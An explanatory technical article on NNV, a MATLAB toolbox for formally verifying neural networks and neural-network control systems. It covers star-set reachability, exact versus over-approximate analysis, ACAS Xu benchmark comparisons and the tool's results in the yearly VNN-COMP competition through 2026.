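# NNV: the neural network verification tool released by Vanderbilt's VeriVITAL lab in 2020

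## What NNV is and the problem it addresses

NNV (Neural Network Verification) is an open-source MATLAB toolbox that tries to prove safety properties of neural networks and of control systems whose controller is a neural network. The user supplies a network, a range of inputs and a description of the outputs that must never occur. NNV computes which outputs the network can produce over the whole range and checks whether any of them is forbidden. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) presented the tool in their paper *NNV* at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a yearly conference on proving properties of software and hardware by computer.

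### The verification problem

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each hidden layer takes the vector x from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The networks that matter most here use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each of their hidden layers computes ReLU(Wx + b). Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

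A verification problem consists of a network N, a set I of inputs, and a set U of unsafe outputs. The task is to decide whether I contains a counterexample, which is an input x whose output N(x) is in U.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out problems of this kind in *Reluplex* for 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network reads five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One property covers every situation in which the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the drone flies at 1,145 or more. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. Here I is the set of all these situations, and U is the set of outputs in which that score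 is above 1,500.

The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the inputs in I can produce. The network is safe exactly when its reachable set and U have no point in common. The same test applies to a control system, but its reachable set consists of the states the system can enter over time from a given set of starting states.

### Why testing cannot settle it

Testing can find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists, because the input set I normally contains infinitely many points. Trying 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs would take ten billion runs and still leave the gaps between grid points untested.

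Nor do the gaps have to be harmless. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1, three ReLU neurons, and the output

20,000 × [max(0, x − 0.3) − 2 max(0, x − 0.30005) + max(0, x − 0.3001)].

The output is zero everywhere except on an interval of width 0.0001, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. If any output above zero counts as unsafe, a thousand random inputs will all miss that interval about nine times in ten.

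Some developers openly accept this risk. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an entrant called SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and reports "safe" if those extremes stay within bounds. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound, because the true extremes can lie beyond the ones SobolBox finds.

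A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it always reaches a definite verdict given enough time. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but incomplete, and it would have no practical use.

Soundness also usually applies to the network as a mathematical function, but computers round numbers when they run it. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, so the running software may not behave as proved in cases extremely close to the boundary.

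### Why exact answers are expensive

Some methods for verifying ReLU networks are both sound and complete, but they can require a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues argue that the verification problem is NP-complete even for properties that consist only of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Here, checking a supposed counterexample means running the network on it and seeing whether the result violates the property.

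For the hard half, they turn a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of three conditions holds, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause at once. Let each variable be a network input that equals 0 or 1, and write "not x" as 1 − x. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

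y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so it can output exactly n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

One gap remains, because network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. To exclude the values in between, Katz and colleagues add the expression g(x) = max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition fails because it allows x = 0.5, where g(x) is 0. Requiring g(x) to equal ε fixes the proof, since only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy that condition.

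In practice, exact verification can take a lot of computation because a ReLU behaves differently for negative and positive inputs. When a neuron's input could be either, an exact method may have to treat the two cases separately, and each additional neuron like this can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so the naive worst case is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. Actual problems are usually much easier. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, and they proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

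The alternative, over-approximate analysis, gives up completeness but keeps soundness. It computes a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain the reachable set. Suppose a network's true outputs range from 0 to 1.8 and the analysis returns 0 to 2.3. If outputs above 3 are unsafe, this proves the network safe without computing the exact range. If outputs above 2 are unsafe, the result is inconclusive, even though the network is safe. NNV offers both exact and over-approximate analysis, and much of its design follows from the difference between them.

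### Where the tool came from

NNV comes from VeriVITAL, a research group at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. Hoang-Dung Tran is the first author of the 2020 paper, with Stanley Bak, Taylor T. Johnson, Diego Manzanas Lopez, Patrick Musau, Luan Viet Nguyen, Weiming Xiang and Xiaodong Yang. According to the project page, Verivital Labs' *NNV Design Studio*, part of the funding came from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Many of the methods had already been published. The reading list in VeriVITAL's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification* includes separate 2019 papers on exact analysis with polyhedra, on star sets (the set representation NNV mainly uses) and on control systems.

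Tran and colleagues chose MATLAB partly because engineers who design cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft) already use it and its simulation environment, Simulink. NNV is free, but it requires paid software. A 2024 copy of its installation instructions lists MATLAB and nine of its add-on toolboxes.

NNV also relies on outside software, so its proofs depend on the correctness of that code as well as on NNV's own algorithms. CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, handles physical systems with nonlinear equations of motion. MPT, the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, performs operations on polytopes (flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions) and draws them. HyST translates descriptions of physical systems between the formats of different tools. The first version of NNV read networks trained in Keras or TensorFlow through a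 converter built around ONNX, a common file format for exchanging neural networks. YALMIP handles some optimisation problems, and MatConvNet handles some image-network operations.

### From network file to verdict

The software has two main modules, a computation engine and an analyzer. In the engine, a constructor first reads a network file and builds an internal object from it. For a control system, a second constructor combines that object with a description of the plant, the physical system that the network controls. A reachability solver then computes the reachable set from the object and a set of inputs or starting states. For a network, it works layer by layer, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input set. The engine's last component, the evaluator, runs the network or the control system on individual inputs.

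The analyzer receives the computed set. A visualizer can plot it, a safety checker compares it with the unsafe region, and a falsifier looks for concrete counterexamples when the comparison is inconclusive.

A user can verify a network with a short script. The example in VeriVITAL's current documentation, *NNV*, loads a network from an ONNX file, lets each of three inputs vary between 0.4 and 0.6, computes an over-approximate output set, and checks whether the first output can be zero or less. The result is 1 for safe, 0 for unsafe or 2 for unknown.

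With exact analysis, NNV computes the reachable set itself, typically as a union of many pieces. It reports "safe" if no piece touches the unsafe region and "unsafe" if any piece does. When the result is "unsafe", the star-set method can trace the overlap back to every input in the range that leads to a forbidden output, giving the user the complete set of counterexamples. A solver like Reluplex, by contrast, stops once it has found a single violating input.

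Over-approximate analysis takes more steps:

1. The solver computes a set that contains the reachable set.
2. If this larger set misses the unsafe region, the true reachable set must miss it too, and the verdict is "safe".
3. If the two overlap, the safety checker returns "uncertain". The overlap may contain real outputs, or only the excess that the approximation added.
4. The falsifier then has the evaluator simulate the system on random inputs. In their study of a car's cruise control, Tran and colleagues used 1,000.
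5. One violation among the simulations makes the verdict "unsafe". If there is none, it is "unknown".

In the last step, NNV uses sampling only to show that a system is unsafe, never to change an "uncertain" result to "safe". Treating a thousand simulations without a violation as proof of safety would make the tool unsound, because the three-neuron network above would pass that test nine times out of ten.

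By 2026 the developers had changed the order in which NNV runs its methods for the yearly verification competition. According to their description in Ladner and colleagues, NNV now samples first, because finding a counterexample early makes the remaining steps unnecessary. If sampling finds none, it tries a fast but loose over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis if the network is small enough. In the competition, each specification describes a counterexample, so a verdict of UNSAT means that no violating input exists (safe) and SAT means that one does (unsafe).

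### What each kind of analysis covered in 2020

Both kinds of analysis in the first version accepted feedforward networks, convolutional networks (the standard design for images, which slides small filters across a picture) and control systems with a feedforward network as controller. The networks had to be sequential, with one layer after another and no branches. NNV supported convolution, max and average pooling, batch normalisation and fully connected layers in convolutional networks.

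NNV offered exact analysis for the activation functions ReLU and satlin, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. Both functions consist of straight segments, so they split a flat-sided set into smaller flat-sided sets that a computer can represent exactly. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves that bend flat sides, so NNV offered only over-approximation for them.

For plants, exact analysis similarly required linear equations of motion and discrete time steps, while over-approximate analysis also accepted nonlinear equations and continuous time. Requiring linear equations is restrictive for anyone who wants a definite answer about a physical machine, because friction and air resistance tend to make the equations nonlinear. Exact analysis had better support for parallel computing than over-approximate analysis, which supported it only in part.

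### Later versions

*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) added support for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next; networks that label every pixel of an image; and neural ordinary differential equations, which replace a stack of layers with a differential equation. This version also reads ONNX files directly, along with VNNLIB, the community's standard format for properties. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, September 2026) extended the tool to video, graph-structured data, fairness properties and small errors in a network's own weights. NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for sound analysis. The set it computes in this mode may leave out some real outputs, so a "safe" result holds only with a stated probability and confidence. Tumlin and colleagues say that NNV3 does not yet handle attention or autoregressive architectures,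 which rules out today's large language models. The documentation site lists vision transformers, which use attention, as supported, but the paper mentions only that work on transformers has begun.

The same group has also written a successor in Python, n2v, which first entered the verification competition in 2026. It works directly with the machine-learning library PyTorch and needs no MATLAB licence. It keeps NNV's exact and over-approximate analyses and its probabilistic mode. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues (2025), presents a different Python tool from the University of Florida, where NNV's first author now works. That tool can also compute how likely a violation is.

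## How NNV computes what a network can output

NNV runs a network on a whole set of inputs at once. Each hidden layer's weights and biases stretch and move the set, and then ReLU changes any negative coordinates to zero. NNV therefore needs to store sets in a form that makes both steps quick to compute.

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

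y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The neurons receive z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 0.5. For negative x, both produce zero. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first is active, so y equals x. Above 0.5, the second neuron cancels any further growth, so y stays at 0.5. The reachable set is therefore the interval from 0 to 0.5. The network satisfies a requirement that y stay below 0.6, but not every method in NNV can prove it.

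### Star sets

A star set consists of all points

x = c + Σ αᵢvᵢ, with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is the centre, the vᵢ are direction vectors, and the predicate variables αᵢ set how far to move along each direction. Each row of the matrix P, with the matching entry of q, gives one linear inequality that the α's must satisfy. In NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues use this definition as the template for all the tool's star-type sets, including the newer ones for video and graphs.

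The example's input set has centre 0, a single direction vector 1, and the constraints α ≤ 1 and −α ≤ 1. Any bounded convex polyhedron can be written as a star in the same way, with the centre at zero, the coordinate axes as directions, and the polyhedron's inequalities copied into P and q.

Applying a layer's weights W and biases b to a star gives

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + Σ αᵢ(Wvᵢ).

The result is another star, with a new centre and new directions but the same constraints on α. Computing it takes one matrix-vector product for the centre and one for each direction. In the example, the centre becomes (0, −0.5) and the direction becomes (1, 1), while α still runs from −1 to 1.

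Cutting a star is just as simple. To keep only the points that satisfy h·x ≤ g, NNV substitutes the formula for x and gets

Σ αᵢ(h·vᵢ) ≤ g − h·c.

This is one more inequality on α, so NNV adds a row to P and leaves the centre and the directions alone.

Polyhedra make the first of these operations slow. A computer can store a polyhedron as a list of half-spaces (one inequality per flat side) or as a list of vertices (its corners). Cutting is easy with half-spaces, but multiplying by a general weight matrix is easy only with vertices, so a program has to keep converting between the two. The list of vertices can be far longer than the list of half-spaces. For example, a box in 50 dimensions has 100 sides and more than 10¹⁵ corners. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) names this conversion as the reason polytopes (bounded polyhedra)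 are slow. A star avoids the conversion because its constraints apply to the α's. An exact analysis of an ACAS Xu network needs only five α's, one for each input.

### Exact analysis: splitting the set

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, set out the exact and over-approximate methods that NNV builds on. The exact method goes through the network layer by layer. After applying the weights and biases, it takes the layer's neurons one at a time and looks at the range of the neuron's input z over the star:

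- If z is never negative, ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is.
- If z is never positive, the neuron always produces zero, so NNV sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every direction vector.
- If z can have either sign, the neuron is unstable. NNV cuts the star into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z ≤ 0, sets the coordinate to zero in the second part, and keeps both.

In the example, z₁ ranges from −1 to 1, so the first neuron splits the star at α = 0. On the negative side z₂ lies between −1.5 and −0.5, and no second split is necessary. On the positive side z₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so NNV splits that part again at α = 0.5. Three stars come out:

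| Range of α | Outputs of the two neurons | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | α and 0 | α, so 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | α and α − 0.5 | 0.5 |

Their union is the true range, 0 to 0.5. No star contains a value of 0.6 or more, so NNV reports "safe".

Two neurons could have produced four stars, and N neurons could produce 2ᴺ. The fourth star is missing here because x cannot be negative while x − 0.5 is positive. Dependencies like this keep the number far below the worst case in many real problems, though it can still be large. In one exact analysis of an ACAS Xu network, Tran and colleagues got 421 stars. For another network and property, Bak and colleagues counted 338,600.

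The stars are independent, so NNV can process them on separate processor cores. Each star also stays fairly small, because it goes through at most N splits and each split adds only one constraint.

### Finding out where to split

To decide whether a neuron is unstable, NNV needs the smallest and largest values of z over the star. Because z is a linear expression in the α's and the constraints are linear inequalities, finding each of these values means solving a linear program. Solvers handle a single one quickly, but a large network requires a great many. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a layer with 224 × 224 × 32 values. Two linear programs for each value make about 3.2 million, which would take around nine hours at 0.01 seconds each.

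NNV first estimates the range of z without solving a linear program. To find the largest value, it sets each αᵢ to whichever end of its own range makes z largest and adds up the terms. It finds the smallest value the same way. This ignores any constraint that links several α's, so the estimated range may be too wide but never too narrow. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, so NNV solves linear programs only for the remaining neurons.

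The example shows why the solver is still necessary. After the first split, the negative part has the extra constraint α ≤ 0. An estimate based on the original range of α, from −1 to 1, would give z₂ an upper bound of 0.5, so a split would seem necessary. Solving a linear program that includes the new constraint gives an upper bound of −0.5, so no split is needed.

Bak and colleagues extended the idea in nnenum, a separate Python tool that uses the same exact method. For each star, nnenum stores a simpler enclosing set for quick estimates and one known point inside the star. If z is positive at that point, the tool only needs to check whether z can also be negative, which takes one linear program instead of two. Bak and colleagues also note that nnenum and NNV both solve these programs numerically, so their "exact" analysis is still subject to rounding errors.

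### Tracing an unsafe output back to its inputs

The weights and biases change a star's centre and directions, and the splits add constraints, but each α in a final star is the same variable that described the input. NNV can therefore add the condition "the output is unsafe" to a final star's constraints, then apply those constraints to the input star's centre and directions. The result is the set of all inputs that follow this path through the network and produce an unsafe output.

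Suppose the example had a stricter requirement, that y stay below 0.4. The first star is safe because y is 0 there. In the second, y equals α, so the part with α between 0.4 and 0.5 is unsafe. The third, with α between 0.5 and 1, is entirely unsafe. Since α equals x in the input set, the complete set of counterexamples is every x from 0.4 to 1. In the analysis with 421 stars, 60 reached an unsafe region that Tran and colleagues chose for the test, and building the complete set of unsafe inputs from those 60 took about a second.

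### Over-approximate analysis: the triangle

Exact analysis follows every split, even when the outputs are far from the unsafe region. Bak and colleagues point to the ACAS Xu property that limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500. On one network this score is always below 1, so a very rough calculation would prove the property.

The approximate-star method never splits, and keeps a single star from start to finish. For each unstable neuron, with input z between l and u, it introduces a new predicate variable β to stand for the neuron's output and adds three constraints:

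- β ≥ 0
- β ≥ z
- β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because ReLU never returns a negative number or anything smaller than its input. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which ReLU never rises above. Together they form a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU. NNV then sets the neuron's old coordinate to zero and adds a direction vector that puts β in its place.

For the example's first neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so β₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so β₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4. The output is β₁ − β₂. Its largest value is 0.75, at x = 0.5 with β₁ = 0.75 and β₂ = 0. Its smallest is −0.25, at x = 0 with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.25. The method therefore returns a range of −0.25 to 0.75, but the true range is 0 to 0.5.

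This overlaps the unsafe region, since 0.75 is above 0.6. The random simulations that follow cannot find a violation because the network's actual output never exceeds 0.5, so the final verdict is "unknown".

Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, note that no convex set with straight sides can enclose ReLU more tightly than this triangle. This holds for each neuron by itself, but the error in the example comes from treating the two neurons separately. At x = 0.5, the first triangle allows β₁ = 0.75 and the second allows β₂ = 0. The tightest convex set around both neurons together would exclude this combination and give y its true range of 0 to 0.5.

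In return, the amount of computation grows much more slowly. A network with N neurons adds at most N variables and 3N constraints to one star, instead of producing up to 2ᴺ stars. The linear programs still get larger with every layer, so NNV also has a relaxed-star method that needs less computation but gives a looser result. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), the relaxed set always contains the approximate set, which contains the exact set. When the relaxation parameter is zero, the relaxed and approximate methods are identical.

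For sigmoid and tanh, NNV encloses the outputs in a star with straight lines above and below the curve. Antal and colleagues extend exact analysis to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. They use the same split as for ReLU and scale the negative part.

### Polyhedra, zonotopes and abstract domains

NNV also includes three older kinds of analysis for ordinary feedforward networks. On the worked example they compare with the star methods as follows:

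| Method | Treatment of an unstable neuron | Range found for y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polyhedron | Split | 0 to 0.5 |
| Exact star | Split | 0 to 0.5 |
| Approximate star | Triangle with three constraints | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Zonotope | Parallelogram | −0.5 to 0.875 |
| Abstract domain | Larger triangle with two constraints | −0.5 to 1 |

The polyhedron method splits the same way as the exact-star method, but it is slower because it converts between half-spaces and vertices. It timed out on most of the ACAS Xu networks when Tran and colleagues evaluated NNV for the CAV paper.

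A zonotope is a star whose α's each range freely between −1 and 1. With no other constraints to consider, the largest value of any coordinate is the centre plus the absolute values of the direction entries, and no linear program is necessary. The price is that a zonotope must be symmetric about its centre. A triangle is not, so NNV has to enclose ReLU in a parallelogram with twice the triangle's area. With new variables ε₁ and ε₂ between −1 and 1, the example's two neurons become

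0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25ε₁ and 0.0625 + 0.25x + 0.1875ε₂.

Subtracting the second from the first gives y = 0.1875 + 0.25x + 0.25ε₁ − 0.1875ε₂. The absolute values of the three coefficients add up to 0.6875, so y lies between −0.5 and 0.875. The parallelogram includes points where the first neuron outputs −0.5, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

The abstract-domain method comes from the DeepPoly verifier. It keeps the triangle's upper line but only one of its two lower ones, for example β ≥ 0 without β ≥ z. The published CAV paper and its preprint describe different ways of getting ranges from these bounds. In the published version, NNV estimates them from the ranges of the new predicate variables. In the example, β₁ lies between 0 and 1 and β₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. The preprint by Tran and colleagues instead describes "back-tracking", which rewrites a neuron's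 bounds in terms of earlier layers until only the network's inputs remain. This can preserve more of the connection between neurons that depend on the same input, although both approaches give the same range in this example. The difference affects NNV's ACAS Xu results, where the published version ran faster on one property and proved fewer networks safe.

The choice of set matters more in deeper networks, because small errors in early layers widen the ranges in later ones. In the star-set paper, Tran and colleagues measured the largest change to every pixel of a handwritten digit for which each method could still prove that the classification was stable. For two networks with a single hidden layer, the zonotope, abstract-domain and approximate-star methods all reached the same limit. For a network with five hidden layers and 250 neurons, the limits were 0.0087, 0.0095 and 0.0101 respectively.

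### ImageStars

For image networks, NNV uses a version of the star set in which the centre and the directions are images. If one pixel can vary by up to 2 either way, the centre is the original image, the only direction is an image with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere, and α ranges from −2 to 2.

Convolution and average pooling are linear, so NNV applies them to the centre and to each direction image separately, adding the bias only to the centre. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels, can require splitting the set. In an example from Tran and colleagues, two pixels in a block have the values 4 + α and 3, and the others are always smaller. The first pixel is the largest only if α ≥ −1, so exact analysis splits the set at α = −1. Over-approximate analysis instead introduces a variable β with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6, where 6 is the largest value the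 block can contain.

The same paper compares ImageStars with the zonotope method and DeepPoly's method, both reimplemented by the NNV team in its own tool. The test darkened bright pixels in 100 images of handwritten digits. On a medium-sized network at the hardest setting, the approximate ImageStar method proved 88 cases robust, and DeepPoly's method proved 38. The zonotope method proved none on any of the networks. It was also the slowest on the image for which the paper gives times, taking 93 seconds compared with 0.74 for the ImageStar method, because it introduced so many new variables.

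Tran and colleagues also analysed VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. They started with a photograph of a bell pepper and an adversarial attack, which is a small change to the image designed to make the network misclassify it. They then applied between 50% and 99% of that change. At 98%, exact analysis found an image that VGG19 labelled as a strawberry, which showed that the network was not robust. Approximate analysis of the same set of images returned "unknown". But exact analysis could be much slower, taking 1,770 seconds in one of the 50% cases, compared with 197 for the approximate method.

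These results are weaker evidence about large networks than the parameter count suggests. Each input set was a line segment between the original image and the attacked one, with a single predicate variable and a length of at most 0.0000002 times the full attack. Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set affects performance most, and that every method, including theirs, scales to large networks only when that set is small.

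Memory is another limit, because an ImageStar stores a full image for every direction. StarV, a later Python tool from the University of Florida, stores only the non-zero entries. Tran and colleagues report using this change to verify VGG16 on a local computer against attacks on up to 3,000 pixels.

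## NNV against other verifiers: ACAS Xu and the yearly competition

NNV's developers first compared it with other verifiers on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the Reluplex study. The system's designers computed the best advice for every situation and stored it in a 2 GB lookup table, which they then compressed into 45 neural networks that take up 3 MB. Bak and colleagues point out that this compression is not exact, so someone has to check that the networks still give sensible advice.

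Two of the quantities that describe an encounter determine which network to run, and their values give the networks their numbers, from 1-1 to 5-9. The chosen network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and uses the remaining quantities to score each possible instruction. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

Properties 3 and 4 concern another aircraft that is close and directly ahead. In property 3 it is flying towards the drone, and in property 4 it is flying away but more slowly than the drone, so the gap is still closing. Both properties require that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score, so the system must recommend a turn. They are more meaningful than property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score to at most 1,500. Bak and colleagues call that limit strange because the system only compares scores with each other, so their absolute size is irrelevant.

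### The 2020 results

Tran and colleagues checked both properties on all 45 networks, using four cores of a desktop computer. They left out properties 1 and 2, partly because of their long running times. NNV had three rivals:

- Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, and then repairs the pairs that break the ReLU rule.
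- Marabou is a newer and faster version of Reluplex. It also has a divide-and-conquer mode, which breaks a problem into smaller ones.
- ReluVal computes an over-approximate range for the outputs. If the range is too wide to settle the question, it divides the input region and tries again on the parts.

The table gives the number of networks for which each method reached a verdict, and its total time in seconds.

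| Method | Property 3: networks decided | Time | Property 4: networks decided | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 | 45 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 45 | 19,466 | 45 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 45 | 111,880 | 45 | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 | 45 | 27 |
| NNV, exact star | 45 | 1,371 | 45 | 470 |
| NNV, approximate star | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| NNV, zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
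| NNV, abstract domain | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

For each property, every method that decided all 45 networks found 42 safe and 3 unsafe. The paper's explanation of its table reverses the labels, defining SAT as safe and UNSAT as unsafe. UNSAT means safe here, as usual, because the table lists 42 networks as UNSAT and the text describes the approximate-star method's 29 UNSAT results as proofs of safety.

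Results varied widely between the networks in these totals. The appendix to Tran and colleagues' preprint lists the number of stars that exact analysis produced for each network. On property 3, the count ranged from 88 for network 5-7, which took 1.8 seconds, to 70,631 for network 1-1, which took 399 seconds. Three networks accounted for more than half of the total time. On property 4, the count ranged from 157 to 19,143.

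### What the speedups compare

The paper reports that exact star was 20.7 times faster than Reluplex and 14.2 times faster than Marabou on property 3, and 25.3 and 18.0 times faster, respectively, on property 4. These comparisons are fair in that all three tools decided every network. The 81.6-fold speedup over Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode is less representative because that mode spent about 20 of its 31 hours on network 1-1. Without that network, the ratio falls to about 39.

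The paper never compares exact star with ReluVal, which also decided every network. ReluVal was about three times faster on property 3 and 17 times faster on property 4. Exact star was faster on only two of the 45 networks for property 3. On one of those, network 3-6, it took 8 seconds and ReluVal took 139. In NNV's favour, exact star computes the whole reachable set, which ReluVal does not need to reach a verdict.

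Approximate star has the largest speedups. On property 3, the paper reports that it was 547 times faster than Reluplex, 374 times faster than Marabou and 8 times faster than ReluVal. But it left 16 networks undecided, 13 of them safe, and these included most of the ones that took the other tools longest. The preprint's appendix allows a fairer comparison on the 29 networks that approximate star proved safe. Approximate star took about 28 seconds in total on those and Reluplex took about 5,300, so the speedup is closer to 190 times. ReluVal was slightly faster than approximate star, at about 22 seconds.

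NNV's developers also argue in the paper that approximate star is much less conservative than the zonotope and abstract-domain methods, because it proved many more networks safe. The zonotope result is the same in both versions of the paper, but the abstract-domain result differs. For property 3, the preprint's text and appendix report that the abstract-domain method proved 19 networks safe, while its summary table lists 10. The published version describes the method differently and reports zero. Three of the original 19 were networks that approximate star could not prove safe, which is odd if the abstract-domain method is supposed to be more conservative. The zero is therefore weak evidence about DeepPoly itself, since NNV's developers ran their own version of its method.

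### A faster version of the same method

At the same 2020 conference, Bak and colleagues, including Tran and Taylor Johnson from the NNV paper, presented a version of the exact star method that was over 100 times faster than NNV's. They paired properties 1 to 4 with all 45 networks and solved each of the 180 resulting problems in under ten minutes on a laptop. According to the paper, no earlier method had done this.

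The new version explores the same paths through a network as NNV does, where a path is one combination of active and inactive neurons. On property 9 and network 3-3, both tools reported the same number of paths, but NNV took about 150 times as long. Bak and colleagues tested their changes one at a time in their own Python program, so the gains below do not come from leaving MATLAB:

- NNV's method takes all the stars through one layer before starting on the next. The new program follows one star to the output before returning to the others. This raised the number of problems solved within ten minutes from about 90 to about 120. Most of the gain came from unsafe networks, where the program can stop at the first violation.
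- The cheaper tests for unstable neurons described earlier raised the number to about 145.
- Two smaller changes helped further. The program computes the ranges of all neurons in a layer at once, so that later splits can reuse them, and it shrinks the simple enclosing set after each split. A quick way of shrinking this set worked better than a more accurate one that required more linear programs.
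- With these changes in place, running the program on 12 threads solved all 180.

Stopping at the first violation has a cost, because the program then returns one counterexample and not the complete set.

These results also weaken the case for approximate star on ACAS Xu. It proved only 68 of the 180 problems, and the faster exact method solved those quickly too. On the problem with the largest difference in time, exact analysis took 3.1 seconds and approximate analysis took 1.2.

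Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, was usually faster than the new program on the problems it finished, especially on property 1, where a rough estimate is enough. With property 1 excluded, the new program was generally faster on problems that took more than about two seconds. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their changes too closely to ACAS Xu. They also think that following every path is the wrong approach for large image networks, which have too many paths.

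The work became the exact mode of nnenum, which later added several levels of over-approximation and has competed against NNV since.

### The yearly competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run every year since 2020. It is a broader test than ACAS Xu, and other teams choose most of the problems. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark.

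Under the current rules, a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. An "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score proportionally, with negative totals counted as zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks. When two tools give different verdicts, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that produces it.

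One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones. In 2026, a tool called NeuralSAT solved 963 problems but scored zero on a benchmark of text classifiers because it got 86 others wrong. NNV solved 899 with no errors and scored 83.2.

NNV finished ninth in the 2021 competition, where its entry covered six benchmarks, including ACAS Xu (*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). It finished sixth in 2023, with 176.4 points (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023). In 2024 it finished fifth of eight, just behind nnenum (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024).

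NNV's 2025 result depends on how rounding errors are treated. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and narrowly satisfy it on another, so they published two rankings. The main one accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it. NNV came fifth of seven in that ranking, with 796.4 points and no wrong answers, against 1,566.9 points for the winner. The other ranking also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. There NNV came sixth, behind nnenum, with 19 wrong answers.

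NNV had declared all 19 cases safe. The inputs only just fail to violate the property, so they show how close to the boundary some of NNV's "safe" verdicts were, but they do not prove that NNV was unsound. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule so that near misses earn points for the tool that found them but no longer count against a tool that answered "safe".

In 2026 NNV came fifth of 13, with 1,149.5 points against the winner's 2,344.0, and it does not appear in the list of tools with incorrect results. That is about half of the winner's score, as in 2025. Its Python successor, n2v, came eighth, and nnenum came eleventh with 58 incorrect results. NNV's record was very uneven across benchmarks:

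| Benchmark in 2026 | Problems | NNV solved | Best tool solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 177 | 186 |
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Text classifiers | 1,080 | 899 | 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 105 | 160 |
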